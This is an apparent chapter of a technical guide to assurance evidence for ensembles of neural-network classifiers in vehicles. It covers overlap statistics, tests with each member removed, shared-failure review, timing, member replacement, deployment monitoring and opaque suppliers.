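The file should state the rule for combining the classifiers' answers precisely enough for someone else to program it, including the thresholds, how ties are handled and what happens when an answer is late or missing. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* points out that most neural networks have no default "don't know" output. The developer therefore has to build any option to reject an input, and the file should include separate test results for it.

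The fallback needs to be tested in the real vehicle. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran their experimental golf cart on rollers for the 2020 notes, they found that after a single brake command it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, even if the danger had passed. This had not shown up in the simulator. A car that behaved the same way and braked whenever two ensemble members disagreed could stop in traffic after one brief disagreement.

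### Overlap results with intervals and by operating condition

The overlap results should start with a four-cell table of right and wrong answers for each pair of members. Reporting these counts separately from the ensemble's final output lets a reviewer see whether a poor result comes from the combining rule or from the members.

Each rate should have a confidence interval, because another 10,000 images would give a slightly different count. The method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For the 310 failures shared by A and B, the interval is about 2.8% to 3.5%.

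The developer should also report results separately for each operating condition. Suppose 120 of the 310 shared failures fall among 1,000 night images, a milder contrast between day and night than in the earlier example.

| Images | Shared failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 310 | 3.1% | 2.8% to 3.5% |
| 1,000 at night | 120 | 12% | 10.1% to 14.2% |
| 9,000 others | 190 | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% |

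If the vehicle can tolerate joint failures on 4% of images, the overall result passes even at the top of its interval, but the night result is three times the limit. The overall interval does not reflect this problem because it accounts only for chance in sampling the images and assumes the mix of day and night is correct.

The interval is also valid only if the images are independent. If they came from 2,500 encounters with four nearly identical frames each, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 2.5% to 3.9%. The file should include the number of encounters as well as the number of images.

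A developer cannot report every condition separately. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations, more than the number of images in the running example. The developer therefore has to choose which conditions to report, preferably before seeing the results. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tables that define the operating conditions for the whole system and, in finer detail, for its learned part. A reviewer could compare such a table with the test results to see which conditions are missing.

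### Results with each member removed

The developer can find out what each member contributes by removing one at a time and repeating the count. This requires no new images if the file already contains every member's answers. In the example below, members A, B and C are each wrong on 500 images, and the system accepts an answer only if all the members in use agree.

| Members in use | Wrong answers accepted | Images rejected |
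|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 245 | 470 |
| A and B | 250 | 440 |
| A and C | 248 | 447 |
| B and C | 440 | 90 |

Adding C to A and B prevents five wrong answers, but it causes 30 more rejections and increases computation by about half. B and C are almost interchangeable, which is consistent with their shared backbone. A provides most of the protection, since the system accepts 195 more wrong answers without it. Testing the ensemble with one member removed at a time can also mislead. Neither B nor C seems necessary in these tests, but A alone would give 500 wrong answers. The file should therefore also include each member's results on its own.

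*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes the benefit of a majority vote as redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected from independent failures that voting actually achieves. The paper applies it to computer programs, but the calculation also works for images. If A, B and C failed independently, a majority vote would make at most about 73 errors instead of 500, an improvement of at least 427. If two or more of them are instead wrong on 485 images, the vote may prevent only 15 errors, less than 4% of the expected improvement.

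### Examined shared failures

For each shared failure, the file should show the image, its label, every member's answer and confidence, the operating condition and the suspected cause. People who did not build the system should check the labels. Several hundred failures take a few days to examine. If there are many thousands, the developer can examine a random sample plus all the dangerous confusions.

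Automated searches that rely on disagreement between networks cannot replace this list. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of DeepXplore, which finds test cases by comparing several networks. If a sensor fault makes all the networks give the same wrong answer, DeepXplore cannot generate that test case. The review also found no method in the papers it covered for identifying and defending against common causes of failure. A developer can instead use the table of common causes to decide which labelled images to collect, such as photographs taken through a dirty lens.

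Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers should not see the verification images, but developers who examine the failures will see some of them. One solution is for a separate test team to keep a second set of images. The developers can then study the failures from the first set, and the test team can test the repaired system on the second.

### Timing and hardware limits

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to check that the hardware suits the model, and give worst-case execution time as an example of a limit to test. For an ensemble, this is the longest time all the members and the combining rule take together on the vehicle's own computer with its other programs running. An average is not enough because the system may have to act on the slowest frame.

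Timing faults can also make the overlap results wrong. In the simulator used for the 2020 notes, about a minute of computing covered only 57 seconds of driving, and the delay accumulated. Timing also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. If two members fell behind by different amounts, the combining rule could compare answers for different frames. Developers often compress networks to fit a vehicle's computer, which can change some of the networks' answers. The overlap counts in the file should come from the compressed versions.

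### Claims not made

Werner and colleagues state that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and is not sufficient for a complete assurance case. An ensemble's review file needs an equally plain statement. For A, B and C, it might read:

- We do not claim that the members fail independently.
- We do not claim safe operation at night or in snow.
- We do not claim protection against deliberately altered images.
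- We do not claim an error rate lower than our tests of the whole system support.

The rest of the system has to keep the classifier within these limits. If the developer makes no claim for night driving, the system must prevent the classifier from operating in the dark. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it falls too low.

### A weak justification and its repair

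A list of architectures doesn't show where the networks fail, so a file needs more than that list to support the claim "The system uses three architectures, and its members are therefore independent." Here, the table of common causes is evidence against the claim, because all three members learned from the same labels and two started from the same backbone. The test results are further evidence against it, since A and B alone share 310 failures, compared with about 25 expected if they failed independently.

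More architectures would not repair the argument. The developer has to drop the claim of independence and describe the system's measured behaviour:

> On 10,000 labelled images, 1,000 of them taken at night, the three-member system accepted 245 wrong answers (2.45%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 2.8%) and rejected 470 images. All three members were trained on the same labels, and members B and C share a backbone, so we claim no benefit from independence. We attach separate results for night images and for each dangerous confusion.

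A reviewer may still reject the system, because 2.45% is a high error rate for reading speed limits, but the decision would now be based on a measured risk that the developer can try to reduce.

### Replacing a member

A more accurate replacement can make an ensemble worse, as the medical device example showed. The new B in that example made 400 errors, and A gave the same wrong class on 300 of those images. Suppose A also gave a different wrong class on another 40.

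| | A with old B | A with new B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by B | 500 | 400 |
| Images rejected | 440 | 260 |
| Shared failures | 310 | 340 |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 250 | 300 |

The system accepts 50 more wrong answers with the new B, because the errors B no longer makes are mainly ones that A did not share. The first two rows would still look like progress in a status report, since B is more accurate and the fallback handles fewer cases.

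In the 2020 notes, Bloomfield and colleagues report how much retraining can change which inputs a network gets wrong. They trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. These made up nearly half of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors. Any overlap with another classifier's errors measured before the retraining would therefore have been out of date. The experiment did not involve images, so the proportion may differ for a traffic sign classifier. The researchers also found such new errors in ensembles. They warn that a retrained camera network might stop compensating for a weakness in a lidar channel, although they did not test this.

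Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. For an ensemble, the developer should also repeat the overlap counts and removal tests, update the table of common causes, and check any confidence threshold. The old and new versions should classify the same stored images so that the developer can list every image whose outcome changed. If the developer used those images to choose or improve the new member, the developer also needs fresh ones.

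In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend introducing changes in stages, starting with a limited number of vehicles, and updating the assurance case before approving it again. They note that several versions may then be on the road at once. The file should therefore record which combinations of members the developer has tested together, because a vehicle that receives a new version of member B but keeps an old version of member A may be running an untested pair.

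### Monitoring in use

After deployment, the system should record each member's answer, the combined answer, the versions and the operating conditions. A change in how often the members disagree can reveal that conditions have shifted or a camera is failing. But same-class failures produce no disagreement, so someone also has to check answers on which the members agreed.

Suppose the developer has people label 1,000 randomly chosen accepted answers each month. If 26 are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.8% to 3.8%. A sample this size would probably reveal a doubling of the error rate, but not a rise from 2.6% to 3%. Night images and other difficult cases need larger samples than random selection would provide.

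Developers can find suspected errors with less work by searching the records for signs whose reading changed in later frames. If both members read a distant sign as 70 and then as 20 when the car comes closer, the first answer was probably a same-class failure. This search will miss signs that both members misread at every distance.

The developer should decide in advance which results trigger action, for example an error rate at night whose whole interval lies above the approved limit. The response might be to forbid night operation until the developer has investigated. The developer should add each confirmed shared failure to the examined list and any new cause to the table of common causes.

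### When a supplier withholds data lineage

A manufacturer may buy networks A and B from different companies that refuse to disclose their training data. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular assurance cases, in which the manufacturer builds its case on its suppliers' cases and links them through stated assumptions. This works well for properties of a single component. But neither supplier can show that its network differs from the other's, because neither knows what the other used, so the manufacturer has to make that argument itself.

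A supplier that will not hand over its images may still answer narrower questions, such as which pretrained backbone, public datasets and labelling company it used. If even this is too sensitive, both suppliers can give their lists to an independent assessor, who reports only the entries that match. The assessor could also compare digital fingerprints of the images, using a method that still recognises a photograph after cropping or resizing. Comparing images would not reveal that two labelling teams followed the same faulty instructions.

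If a supplier refuses to answer, the reviewer should enter "unknown" in the table of common causes and treat it as "yes". Even without knowing the networks' lineage, the manufacturer can measure how often they fail on the same images by testing both on images it collected after the suppliers finalized their versions. The images must be new because a supplier may have trained on any public collection, which would make its network look better than it is. People with no connection to either supplier should label the images.

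Such a test can support a claim about the pair's joint failures in the conditions tested, but it cannot rule out a shared gap in conditions the new images do not cover. The manufacturer should therefore claim no credit for the networks' separate origins. The purchase contract should forbid unannounced updates, because retraining a network makes the measured overlap out of date.
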